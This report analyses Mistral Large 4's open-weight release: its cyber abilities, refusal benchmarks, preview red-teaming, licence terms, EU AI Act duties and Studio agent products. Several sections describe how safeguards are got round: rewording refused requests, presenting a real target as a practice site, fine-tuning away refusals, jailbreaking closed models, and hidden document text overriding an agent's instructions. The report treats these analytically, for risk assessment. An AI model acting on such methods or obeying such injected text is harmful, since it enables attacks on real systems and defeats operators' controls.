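In the press release, Timothée Lacroix of Mistral credits Large 4 with "frontier capabilities in cyber", but neither Mistral nor Orange gives a test result for the variant. The ordinary model did poorly on BB Arena, which tests a task similar to penetration testing, one of the first jobs Orange has planned for the variant. Further training and Orange's own tools could make a large difference. A useful trial would have the variant, the ordinary Large 4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash examine the same systems, then compare how many real flaws each one found and how many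 hours experts spent checking its reports.

According to Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité* (2026), the partnership with Mistral is Orange's first with a developer of large AI models, but Orange calls itself "agnostic" about suppliers and may work with others later.

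## Does publishing the weights help attackers?

Publishing Large 4's weights probably helps attackers a little. They could already download Chinese models that are at least as good at finding security flaws. Mistral trained Large 4 to refuse malicious requests, but people who download the weights can undo that training, and Mistral can't see what they do afterwards.

Attackers and defenders start with much the same work of finding a flaw and showing that it is real. At the preview, Mistral claimed that Large 4 was strong in both offensive and defensive security, according to *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026). The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and close the accounts they come from, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies running on other people's servers.

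### Three weeks of testing

As a first precaution, Mistral withheld the weights during the three-week preview, which Franzen describes as a planned testing period. All requests went through the API, so Mistral could see them and could still change or withdraw the model.

Some testers were red-teaming the model, or deliberately looking for ways it could do harm. Mistral gave them "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This was a sensible choice because tests of the ordinary version would mostly have measured how often it refuses, while the modified version gives a rough idea of what an attacker could do with Large 4 after removing its refusals.

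It is hard to judge how much this testing achieved. Stanciuc notes that Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises, so outsiders don't know which authorities to ask about the results. The model was also still changing, so a finding from the first week may not apply to the published version unless the testers received updates during training. Before the testing was complete, Mistral had already promised to release the weights at the end of the month. It could have postponed the release if the testers had found something serious, but only by breaking a public promise.

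Mistral is also preparing a separate version for more advanced security work. *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this version is for penetration testing, vulnerability analysis and simulated attacks. Only vetted corporate partners will get it, and they may test only their own systems or systems whose owners have expressly agreed.

According to Maier, the open release does not include this version. Withholding it keeps any extra abilities from the public, but is less effective at keeping a more compliant model from attackers, because they can try to make one from the public weights.

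### What a 96.6% refusal rate measures

The remaining precaution is refusal training, which Mistral now takes much more seriously than it once did. When Mistral published its first model in 2023, 404 Media reported that the model gave detailed instructions on murder and ethnic cleansing. In its launch post, Mistral had called community-backed development the surest way to "fight censorship and bias".

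Mistral now reports an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests, the highest it measured among open models:

| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

The requests are the cyber-related ones from three public collections, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT consist mainly of single harmful requests, such as writing a malicious program. AgentHarm gives the model tools and a harmful task with several steps, so it also tests whether an agent will start carrying out the task.

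A high score means the model usually recognises and declines openly malicious requests. This is useful protection against inexperienced people who simply ask for help with a crime.

The ranking is less certain. If Mistral used 100 prompts, the difference between Large 4 and Kimi K3 has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is as large as the lead. The gap to GLM-5.3 is probably real, and the gap to DeepSeek-V4-Pro certainly is. The chart also leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. An attacker would be especially interested in how often they refuse, because they are the two open-weight models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index.

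Large 4's refusal rate could also be lower on one of the three collections than its 96.6% average. If the collections count equally, it could have refused every request in two of them and only 89.8% in the third. A low rate on AgentHarm would be the most worrying, because its tasks are closest to what an attacker would want from a coding agent.

Attackers don't have to reveal their intentions. In BB Arena's tests, Large 4 tried to break into 100 practice websites without refusing once. It was right to do so, because the sites exist for that purpose, but an attacker can describe a real target as a practice site. Large 4 refuses openly malicious prompts and is willing to do defensive work, which shows that it reacts to how a request is presented, but not that it can spot an attacker who claims to be a defender.

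An attacker can also easily reword a refused request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 3.4% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.966²⁰ = 0.50). The true chance is probably lower for requests as blatant as these, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the next. Twenty refusals in a row might attract attention on Mistral's API, but nobody would notice them on a private server.

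Further training can remove a model's refusals altogether, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of safeguards for open-weight models. Maier points out that none of the refusal figures measures how well Large 4 would withstand such training.

### What Mistral saw in its own traffic

According to Antipov, Mistral's release post said the company saw a potential for Large 4 to help with real attacks. It also said that the model refused attempts to attack live targets in the traffic Mistral observed, and that the company would keep working on the guardrails. Maier summarises the post slightly differently, writing that Mistral "observed some cyber misuse in live traffic" and is adjusting its guardrails.

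The two accounts are compatible. Some users probably made malicious requests, and Large 4 refused those that were clearly aimed at a live target but may have helped with others, since a user can ask for a tool to break into a company's network without naming the company. Neither account includes the number of cases or details of the help users received, so it's unclear whether anyone was harmed.

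The refusals on live targets are encouraging, but they have the same weakness as the benchmark results. Mistral can count an attempt as refused only if something in the conversation showed that the target was real. If a user passed off a company's server as a training exercise, Mistral might also mistake the record for ordinary security work.

### Which safeguards reach a downloaded copy?

Mistral learned about this misuse because the requests passed through its own servers. Most of its possible responses also depend on those servers.

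| Safeguard | On Mistral's API | On a downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | active | active until someone removes it |
| Monitoring of requests | possible | impossible for Mistral |
| Closing an account | possible | no effect |
| Improved guardrails | Mistral can apply them to all users | only if the operator downloads a new version |
| Separate safety filter | Mistral can make it compulsory | only if the operator installs it |

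Changing the guardrails protects the API and perhaps future releases, but not the copies people downloaded in October. A criminal with a working copy has no reason to replace it with one that refuses more.

Mistral's usage policy has a similar limit. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that forbids customers to circumvent safety filters or to compromise anyone's security with Mistral's products, including by "creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities". The clause gives Mistral a clear reason to expel a customer, but it won't stop someone who is willing to break the criminal law.

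A safety filter is more useful to honest operators. Mistral AI publishes one called Shieldstral, a separate model that anyone can download. It receives a prompt, an answer or both, together with a yes-or-no question such as whether the text promotes violence. The software then compares the scores that Shieldstral gives to the words "yes" and "no":

probability of "yes" = exp(yes) / [exp(yes) + exp(no)]

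With scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the result is 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. An operator who blocks everything above 0.8 would stop this request. A company that runs Large 4 for thousands of employees could use such a filter to catch an employee who abuses the model. An attacker who runs the model on their own would leave the filter out.

### The case for publishing

The best argument for the release is that similar models were already available. MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do about as well as Large 4 on CyberGym-E2E, and GLM-5.3's safeguards are easy to get around. Attackers could have used these models even if Mistral had kept its weights private, and defenders would have had one fewer model to use.

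In its announcement of the preview, Mistral argued that attackers "increasingly jailbreak" closed models, meaning that they trick the models into ignoring their safety rules. Defenders follow the rules and are refused, as Hugging Face's team was in July, so the restrictions can hurt defenders more than attackers.

This is a good reason to doubt that closed models are safe, but it doesn't make them the same as open ones. The developer of a closed model can notice a successful trick, block it and ban the user, who then has to start again. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model only has to do it once, and can share the result.

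Pierre Stock of Mistral wants as many organisations as possible to have these defensive abilities as soon as possible, because malicious groups may be equipping themselves too. He didn't deny the danger, but said Mistral did not want to frighten people and considered the problem solvable, according to Begeek's *Avec Le Chonk, Mistral place le contrôle des données au premier plan* (2026).

Vetted defenders can get a less restricted model without a public release. But a volunteer who maintains an open-source project may never pass the checks, or even apply. A public release gives such volunteers access if they can afford to run the model or find a host for it.

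### The case against

*Beyond the binary*, a policy paper from the Brussels think tank CFG, supports openness where society can manage the risks. It warns that even well-intentioned openness can make people less safe if nobody can test models, spot misuse and act on it. Large 4 is a difficult case by that standard because Mistral evaluated the model but, by publishing the weights, gave up monitoring and most of its ability to respond.

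Critics of open releases also argue that patching is slower than attacking. A defender who finds a flaw has to write a repair, test it and wait for everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that still has the flaw. If both sides learn of the flaw on the same day, a machine is exposed for:

days exposed = days to repair + days to install − days to prepare an attack

Suppose that a repair takes 20 days, installing it takes another 30, and an attack takes 30 to prepare. The machine is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the repair to five days and the preparation of the attack to three, but installation still takes 30, the machine is exposed for 32 days, even though the repair is ready four times as fast.

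These figures are invented, and AI would help the defender more under different ones. If the repair fell to five days and the attack still took 20 to prepare, the machine would be exposed for only 15 days. The exposure grows whenever AI saves attackers more days than defenders. A model like Large 4 can shorten the repair, but it can't make a hospital restart its computers on a working day. The formula also leaves out the benefit Mistral hopes for, which is that defenders will find and repair flaws before any attacker knows about them.

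Another objection is that every developer can use the excuse that others have already published similar models and one more changes little. After ten such releases, attackers may have gained a great deal, although no single release did much harm. The excuse is also weaker if other developers start to hold back. Z.ai reportedly planned to restrict GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions, and Moonshot has taken a more drastic step with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

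### How much does Large 4 add?

The risk is best measured by what attackers can do with Large 4 that they couldn't do with the next best model, which for most of them is probably very little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did far better in BB Arena's attack exercises and cost much less, so an attacker with a free choice would use that model. Large 4 also needs an expensive server, though an organised group could easily rent one.

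Releasing Large 4's weights adds some risk, because attackers can use it alongside other models. Large 4 and MiMo each solved 79% of the flaws in CyberGym-E2E, or about 104 of 131. If they solved exactly the same ones, Large 4 would add nothing for someone who already has MiMo. If their failures were independent, the two together would solve 96% (1 − 0.21²), or about 125. The actual figure is somewhere in between, since a hard flaw is hard for both. Published results for each flaw would show how much their solved flaws overlap. Defenders gain from a second model in the same way, and they can also use it to check the first one's repairs.

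Large 4 might also add more to what attackers can already do in areas that these tests don't cover. For example, it could be better than the Chinese models at writing fraudulent emails in the smaller European languages, given the range of languages in its training data, but there is hardly any independent evidence of how well it writes in those languages.

### Moonshot removed material from the training data

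Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of cyberattacks, as well as less likely to help with them. Before publishing the model, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

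The removal doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its progress. Its gain over its predecessor shrank by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the model for its customers.

Removing material from the training data has a clear advantage over refusal training, which leaves the ability in the weights. A model that never learned something has to be taught it. *Deep Ignorance* provides some evidence that this protection lasts. O'Brien and colleagues trained small models without text related to biological threats, and these withstood attempts to teach them the missing knowledge far better than models with ordinary safety training. However, the models could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt, and a hacking agent with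 internet access could look up much of what it hadn't learned. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming much more than biological weapons overlap with ordinary biology, so the method may work less well for cybersecurity.

Removing knowledge of attacks from a model also hurts defenders, because the model will be worse at recognising attacks. Mistral made roughly the opposite choice. It promotes Large 4's improved cyber skills and relies on refusals to prevent their misuse.

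Mistral may also have filtered some dangerous material, but it has not said so in its announcements. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, found that the company provided no information about its training data. That was before Large 4, but Mistral has published little more on the subject since.

### What would count as evidence of harm?

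A government institute could measure the added risk more directly than Mistral's refusal rates do. Under secure conditions, it could modify the published weights so that the model no longer refuses requests, test the modified model on a simulated network and compare it with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute already uses such networks and has tested at least one Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The state authorities that tried the preview may have done something similar for Large 4, but Mistral has not published their findings with its own results.

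Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. Security companies with access to the best closed models can reduce the harm from a release like Large 4 by using that time to find and repair flaws before attackers can download an equally good model.

The clearest public evidence of actual misuse is still what Mistral saw on its API before it released the weights. News reports are a poor guide to what has happened since, because attackers who run their own copies leave no record with Mistral, and it is seldom clear from an attack which model the attacker used to prepare it. Even if investigators found Large 4 on a seized server or in an attacker's logs, they would have to work out whether the attacker could have done the same with another model.

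## What do the licence and European law require?

Most organisations can run Large 4, change it and build it into their products without paying Mistral. Companies of any size that sell access to AI models need a separate licence. Because of this condition, Large 4 is not open source, and Mistral can't use the exemption for open-source models in the EU AI Act. The model probably also falls under the Act's stricter rules for models with systemic risk, although neither Mistral nor the European Commission appears to have publicly confirmed this.

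### What the licence allows

Mistral calls the licence "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight" in its documentation. It is a modified version of the MIT licence, a short licence that programmers have used since the 1980s. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell a work. Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the copyright notice and the licence text. The author gives no warranty, so a company normally can't claim damages from the author if the software fails.

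KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, explains that the modified licence lets anyone use, change, further train and redistribute the model, commercially or not. Someone who passes on the weights only has to include the licence notice.

The second paragraph of the licence requires a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, either itself or through an affiliate, to get a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use of Large 4. This applies whatever the company's revenue. A business counts as Model as a Service if outsiders reach the model through an API or another hosted endpoint and have meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. Selling a product in which the model is built into particular functions doesn't count, and neither does forwarding requests to models that somebody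 else runs.

The condition applies to "any commercial use", so a hosting company that wanted Large 4 only to help its own programmers would apparently need Mistral's permission too. It is less clear whether a company that hosts only other developers' models would need it. KIberblick describes the definition as referring to access to "the model", which could mean Large 4 alone, but concludes that the condition affects every provider of model hosting.

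### Four cases

A bank of any size that installs Large 4 on its own servers, to search documents or assist its programmers, needs no further licence. It could probably do the same on rented servers, as long as its own staff install and control the model and the cloud company supplies only the hardware. If the cloud company runs the model and gives the bank an endpoint, the cloud company needs a licence.

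The bank's main risk is the rule on affiliated companies. Large banking groups often own technology firms. If one of these firms sells other businesses access to a hosted model, the whole group may need an agreement with Mistral, including the department that only searches its own documents.

A software firm may sell an accounting program that uses Large 4 to read invoices, because the model performs a fixed function. An API that passes customers' own prompts straight to the model would need a licence. It is less clear whether a chat window in which customers can ask anything would need one. Anyone who types a question has some control over the input, and KIberblick notes that the licence doesn't define when that control becomes meaningful.

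The same uncertainty applies to coding agents, because the user writes the instructions, supplies the code and can often change the standing instructions. Mistral promotes Large 4 mainly for coding, so many firms will face this question. A firm planning such a product should get a written answer from Mistral before launch.

A cloud company that sells access to Large 4, even a small European host, needs a licence from Mistral before it serves paying customers. Customers can already use the model through Mistral's own API, Nvidia, Microsoft Foundry and OpenRouter. Nvidia and Microsoft presumably have agreements with Mistral. OpenRouter mainly forwards requests to other companies' servers, which the model's licence permits. A university that offers its students free access might not need an agreement either, because the requirement covers only commercial use.

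A researcher may publish a fine-tuned copy with the licence notice. Unsloth did much the same with its compressed versions, which keep the original's licence label. The service condition still applies to the weights that came from Mistral, since the researcher can't give others more rights to them than Mistral granted. A host that wants to sell access to the fine-tuned copy therefore needs a licence from Mistral, even if the researcher doesn't object.

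It is less certain which terms the researcher can choose for their own changes. The standard MIT licence leaves that choice open, and nothing in KIberblick's account suggests that Mistral added restrictions. A researcher who used low-rank adaptation could publish just the small file of additions, without Mistral's weights, and choose a licence for that file. Users would still have to download Large 4 under Mistral's terms. However, a company that lets customers fine-tune Large 4 through an API gives them control over the training data and needs a licence.

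### More freedom for big users, less for small hosts

Mistral has used a different modified MIT licence before. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) withdraws all rights from a company whose worldwide revenue exceeds $20 million a month. A manufacturer with revenue of $300 million a year, or $25 million a month, would need a separate agreement to run a model under that licence internally, but it can run Large 4 without one. A small host with revenue of $3 million a year could sell access to a model under the 2025 licence but needs permission to sell access to Large 4.

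Large 3 has the most generous terms of the three. Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, which lets even the largest cloud company sell access without asking permission. Unlike the standard MIT licence, Apache 2.0 expressly grants the right to use any patents the contributors hold on the work, and it is expressly irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms. It also requires anyone who distributes changed files to mark them as changed.

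Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has a similar service condition but applies it from $20 million in group revenue, according to KIberblick. The licence also requires very large products to display the model's name, which Mistral's does not.

| Model | A large manufacturer runs it internally | A small host sells access to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 4 | free | needs a licence from Mistral |
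| Models under Mistral's 2025 modified MIT licence | needs a licence above $20 million a month | free |
| Mistral Large 3 | free | free |
| Kimi K3 | free | free below $20 million in group revenue |

Z.ai and DeepSeek have released earlier models, such as GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, under the MIT licence. If GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have the same terms, their licences are less restrictive than Large 4's. Both models are also stronger in general ability. Meta's Llama licence let most companies use the models commercially but required those with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Muse Spark Open may have different terms. A buyer should read the licence of the exact version, since both Mistral and Moonshot have changed theirs from one model to the next.

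### Why Large 4 isn't open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source. One of the definition's ten criteria is that a licence must not stop anyone from using the work in a particular field, including business. Mistral's licence does not meet this criterion because it restricts one line of business, selling access to models.

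In 2024 the Open Source Initiative added a definition for AI systems, which requires a developer to publish the parameters, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Large 4 would not meet this definition even under Apache 2.0, because Mistral has disclosed so little about its data. IntuitionLabs quotes the initiative's warning that open weights "differ significantly from Open Source AI".

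Mistral used both "open weight" and "open source" at the release, as it had at the preview. "Open weight" appears in the headline of its release post and in the name of the licence. But when the weights came out, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, argued that open source is essential to keep advanced AI from ending up "in the hands of a few actors" (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*).

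Mensch also said that Mistral had raised roughly $6 billion in three years, while other laboratories had raised hundreds of billions. He didn't offer this as a reason for the licence, but it helps explain why Mistral would want to protect its income from the API. In the earlier example, a server rented for $20 an hour and kept fully busy did work for which Mistral charges about $30. A host that had paid nothing to train the model could charge almost a third less than Mistral and still cover the rent. Maier considers the condition a reasonable business choice.

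Critics object more to the word "open" than to the restriction. When Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused it of "open-washing", saying the company had blurred the difference between open weights and open source and kept its training data secret.

Outsiders have measured Large 4 in many ways, and private tests such as FrontierCode reduce the risk that it has seen the answers, so Liesenfeld goes too far in calling true performance evaluation "impossible" without documented data. The criticism is stronger on legal questions, because nobody can tell from the weights alone whether Mistral had the right to use a particular book or photograph. Liesenfeld was also writing about a model with a proper open-source licence, which Large 4 lacks, so the case against calling Large 4 open source is even stronger.

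Mistral has long presented openness as a principle. When it introduced a licence that banned commercial use, it began the announcement by defending openness as a safeguard for "transparency and accountability" (Mistral AI, 2024). Large 4's licence is far more permissive than that one, but it does little for transparency, which depends on what Mistral publishes about how it trained the model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

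The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems and their uses, but it also has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025. In August 2026, two months before the preview of Large 4, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

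A developer's duties depend on the kind of model:

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
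| Test the model, including with simulated attacks | no | no | yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | no | no | yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | no | no | yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure from attack | no | no | yes |

To qualify for the second column, a developer has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence also has to let people access, use, modify and distribute the model freely. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires people to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses, as Mistral's service condition does. Large 4 therefore almost certainly doesn't qualify, although this is a reading of the guidelines and not a decision about the model.

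Large 3's Apache licence would pass this test. Mistral chose stricter terms for Large 4 and so gave up an exemption from the first two duties that would have applied if the model posed no systemic risk.

### Does Large 4 count as a systemic risk?

The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. The estimate for Large 4's main run was 1 to 3 × 10²⁵, or possibly as little as 9.4 × 10²⁴. The Commission's guidelines also count later training, such as reinforcement learning, and computation used to produce synthetic training data. Even at the lowest figure, another 7% would cross the threshold. Large 4 is therefore probably above it, but only Mistral can give the exact total.

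A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total number of operations before a large training run begins, because they already know roughly how many chips they will use and for how long. If Mistral planned to use more than 10²⁵ operations, the notification was due months before the preview.

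Mistral could reasonably argue in its notification that Large 4 poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation. The Act is concerned with abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Large 4 scores 26 on the Intelligence Index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, Large 4 is good at finding security flaws, and Mistral can't recall the weights. The stricter duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of business users.

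The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment before the EU's legislators in 2026, should make little difference to these rules. The Commission's November 2025 proposal mainly postpones the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps a bank decide who gets a loan, and leaves the threshold and duties in the table unchanged.

### What Mistral has signed and published

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission (2025), the safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, who have to manage systemic risks.

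Mistral has signed the Code and is on the Commission's list of signatories. The signature is a promise about all the company's models, so it doesn't show what Mistral did for Large 4.

If Large 4 has systemic risk, the Code requires Mistral to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. Signatories must always examine four risks, including help with cyberattacks. The refusal tests and the red-teaming during the preview would be obvious material for the report. Mistral does not have to publish the full text, so leaving it off the company's website would not be a breach.

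Much the same is true of the technical documentation, which the authorities can request. Companies that build on Large 4 are also entitled to some of it, and signatories of the Code normally have to supply it within 14 days of a request. The software firm with the invoice program could use this right to ask about the model's known limits.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0*, a public page with a documentation file, classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. This may mean that Mistral put Large 3 below the threshold. That is plausible, because a model with 41 billion active parameters would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, compared with 32 trillion for Large 4. The label could also cover models both with and without systemic risk, so it isn't firm evidence.

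Mistral has published Large 4's weights, licence, model card and ordinary documentation. KIberblick reported at the release that a detailed technical report would follow. Mistral does not appear to have announced whether it notified the Commission. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and an entry for Large 4 would settle the question.

The law requires every developer to publish a summary of the training content by the time a model goes on the market. The summary must describe the main sources, including the websites that supplied the most text. It is unclear whether Mistral has published one for Large 4. A summary would fill only part of the gap that critics complain about, because the Commission's template requires only broad ranges for the amount of data.

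### Do users take on Mistral's duties?

People who fine-tune Large 4 will hardly ever become responsible for it as a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines normally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Suppose the researcher trains Large 4 on 100 million tokens. At six operations per active parameter and token, this takes:

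6 × 52 billion × 100 million = 3.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

A third of 10²⁵ is 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 100,000 times as much. Even then, the new developer would have obligations only for the modification, such as documenting the data added.

The Act's rules for AI systems are separate and depend on what the system does. If the bank uses Large 4 to search its own manuals, it has few duties under the Act beyond making sure its staff understand the tool. If it uses Large 4 to build a system that assesses loan applicants, the high-risk rules will apply to that system once they take effect, and the bank will have to manage its risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Mistral's documentation can help, but the bank remains responsible for the work.

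## What do Mistral's own products add?

Most companies can use Large 4 without paying Mistral, so Mistral earns its money from related products and services, such as servers, software for building agents and help with further training. Its main product for businesses, Mistral Studio, connects a model to a company's data and programs and controls what the model may do with them. Several large companies use Studio, but none appears to have published measured results from Large 4 itself, except in cybersecurity.

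### How Mistral earns money from a free model

| What Mistral sells | What the customer pays for |
| --- | --- |
| API access | the tokens the model reads and writes |
| Studio, for building and running agents | a plan, with some functions only in the Enterprise tier |
| Vibe, for office work and coding | a plan |
| Forge, for training custom models | a licence, work on the training data, and Mistral scientists who join the customer's team |
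| Computing power | the use of Mistral's servers |
| Commercial licences for Large 4 | the right to sell access to the model |

Ordinary office use of the API brings in very little revenue. The 1,000-employee company in the earlier example would pay $42 a day, or about $11,000 a year. Coding agents bring in much more. If 100 programmers each start 20 tasks a day at $0.80 per task, they spend about $416,000 a year. But a customer that runs the weights on its own servers pays Mistral nothing for tokens, so Mistral has to sell it something else. Sacra's *Agents API Turns Mistral Into Workflow Platform* links Mistral's move into business software to cheap open models, which made it harder to stand out with a model alone.

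Free weights can also help win paying customers. Pierre Stock told Nolan that banks, manufacturers and other regulated businesses ask above all for "business continuity", because they worry about losing access to closed models. These customers may be more willing to pay for Mistral's API if they know they could run the model themselves in an emergency.

Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which announced a €3 billion funding round before Large 4 came out, reports that more than 125 large companies are customers, including Airbus and HSBC. It doesn't break down Mistral's income by product, so outsiders can't tell how much comes from models and how much from services.

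### How Studio runs an agent

Mistral launched Studio in October 2025 and expanded it in November 2026. Developers can use it to build agents, workflows and apps. An agent decides each step based on what it has found so far. A workflow is ordinary code that follows fixed rules, although some steps can call an agent. An app gives employees a screen where they can check results and approve actions.

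A company that uses Mistral's Studio is not necessarily using Large 4. A developer defines an agent in a few lines of Python, with a name, a model and written instructions. The first example in the *Studio* documentation uses Mistral Medium, and switching to another model means changing one line. Mistral also offers Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on its platform, although Stock has questioned whether businesses should trust Chinese models.

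The developer then gives the agent connectors, which link it to programs such as SharePoint, Gmail or Salesforce. The agent uses their functions, such as searching customer records, much as a coding agent runs commands. Studio supplies the stored login details. Developers can also add "skills", which are written procedures for particular jobs, and isolated computers where the agent can run code.

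Administrators decide which connectors each team gets and can switch off single functions. Mistral's *Bringing more control over your connectors* (2026) gives the example of a finance team whose agents can read internal data but can't reach the open web. An administrator could also leave a document store connected and block only "delete_file". Blocking the function is safer than telling the model never to delete files, because a model can fail to follow instructions, and text hidden in a document can override them. Automated jobs can run under a service account, an identity with its own permissions, so that they don't inherit all the access rights of the programmer who wrote them.

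Studio can record every model call and function call in a trace, and its evaluations compare two versions of a system on real cases. Both are available only to Enterprise customers. A smaller company can still deploy an agent, but it needs another way to test and monitor it.

### One shipment, from documents to release

Mistral's April announcement, *Workflows for work that runs the business* (2026), describes a customer's system for releasing cargo. The customer is probably the French shipping company CMA CGM, which uses Studio for this purpose. The example below uses an invented container but follows the steps Mistral describes.

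A container arrives with a customs declaration for "electronic goods", and its documents start the workflow. A model extracts the contents, weight and sender from them. Code checks these details against customs rules and looks for contradictions. The workflow flags the shipment because the safety sheet mentions lithium batteries, which count as dangerous goods, and the declaration omits them.

The workflow then reaches the command `wait_for_input()`, stops and notifies an employee. It uses no computing power while it waits, even if nobody answers until Monday. The employee obtains a corrected declaration and approves the shipment. The workflow continues from the same point and releases the container, and Studio records every step.

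Mistral built its workflow system on Temporal, a program that saves the state of a process as it runs. If the connection to a customs database fails, the workflow resumes where it left off. Saving the state doesn't help if the model misreads a document.

Suppose 1,000 shipments arrive in a day, 20 have a real problem, and the workflow flags 60, including 19 of those 20. Staff check 60 shipments instead of 1,000, but one bad shipment leaves the port unchecked. The company can estimate how often this happens by testing the workflow on old shipments with known problems. Even if the workflow catches every one, the company needs about 300 such cases to be 95% confident that the workflow misses fewer than 1% of problem shipments (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

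### Which parts can run on the customer's machines?

| Part | On the customer's own machines? |
| --- | --- |
| Large 4 | yes, with a large enough server |
| Agents and workflows | yes |
| The control system for workflows | in April 2026, Mistral hosted it |
| Apps | no, only on Mistral's cloud |

The control system starts workflows and tracks their progress, while the customer's servers carry out the steps. BNP Paribas, a French bank, says it runs Studio on its own infrastructure, so Mistral may now let some customers host the control system too. A company that doesn't want an app on Mistral's cloud can connect its own approval page to a workflow.

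In April, Mistral promised that a customer's data would stay "within your perimeter". For a workflow that uses a model, this is fully true only if the model also runs there. If the cargo workflow calls Large 4 through Mistral's API, the text of the shipping documents goes to Mistral's servers. The Spanish bank ABANCA runs Studio in its own cloud environment but gets the model's answers from Mistral.

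Customers also have to keep up with changes to Studio. Mistral's documentation lists the older Agents API as deprecated, and the replacement doesn't support everything the old API did. Companies that built agents with the old API will have to rewrite parts of them.

Employees can use the finished agents and workflows in Vibe, Mistral's assistant. According to Mistral's *Platform overview*, Vibe runs on the web and on phones for general work, and in a terminal or editor for coding. A specialist with no programming experience can describe a process to Vibe and get a first draft of a workflow, which a developer then corrects.

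### What Forge trains

Studio gives a model access to a company's knowledge without changing the model's parameters. Studio can search the company's documents and add relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This works well for facts that change often, such as prices, but less well for tasks that require proficiency in something nearly absent from the model's training data, such as a private programming language.

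Forge, which Mistral introduced in March 2026, changes a model's parameters. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* lists services ranging from fine-tuning to full pre-training on a customer's own mix of data. Most customers will presumably start from one of Mistral's open-weight models, since few could afford anything like the 3,800 GPUs Mistral used to train Large 4 from scratch.

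The customer supplies documents, code and other records. Reinforcement learning also requires practice tasks and a reliable way to score the attempts. Mistral AI offers to generate artificial examples, including cases that are rare in the customer's records. The customer's experts should check these examples, because a model trained on them can learn any mistakes they contain.

Mistral says it trained Large 4 in the same environment it offers through Forge. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that this software can run tens of thousands of attempts at practice tasks at once. It assembles each task from ready-made parts, such as an isolated computer, a search engine and a set of tests. Attempts and training run separately, so one slow attempt doesn't hold up the rest.

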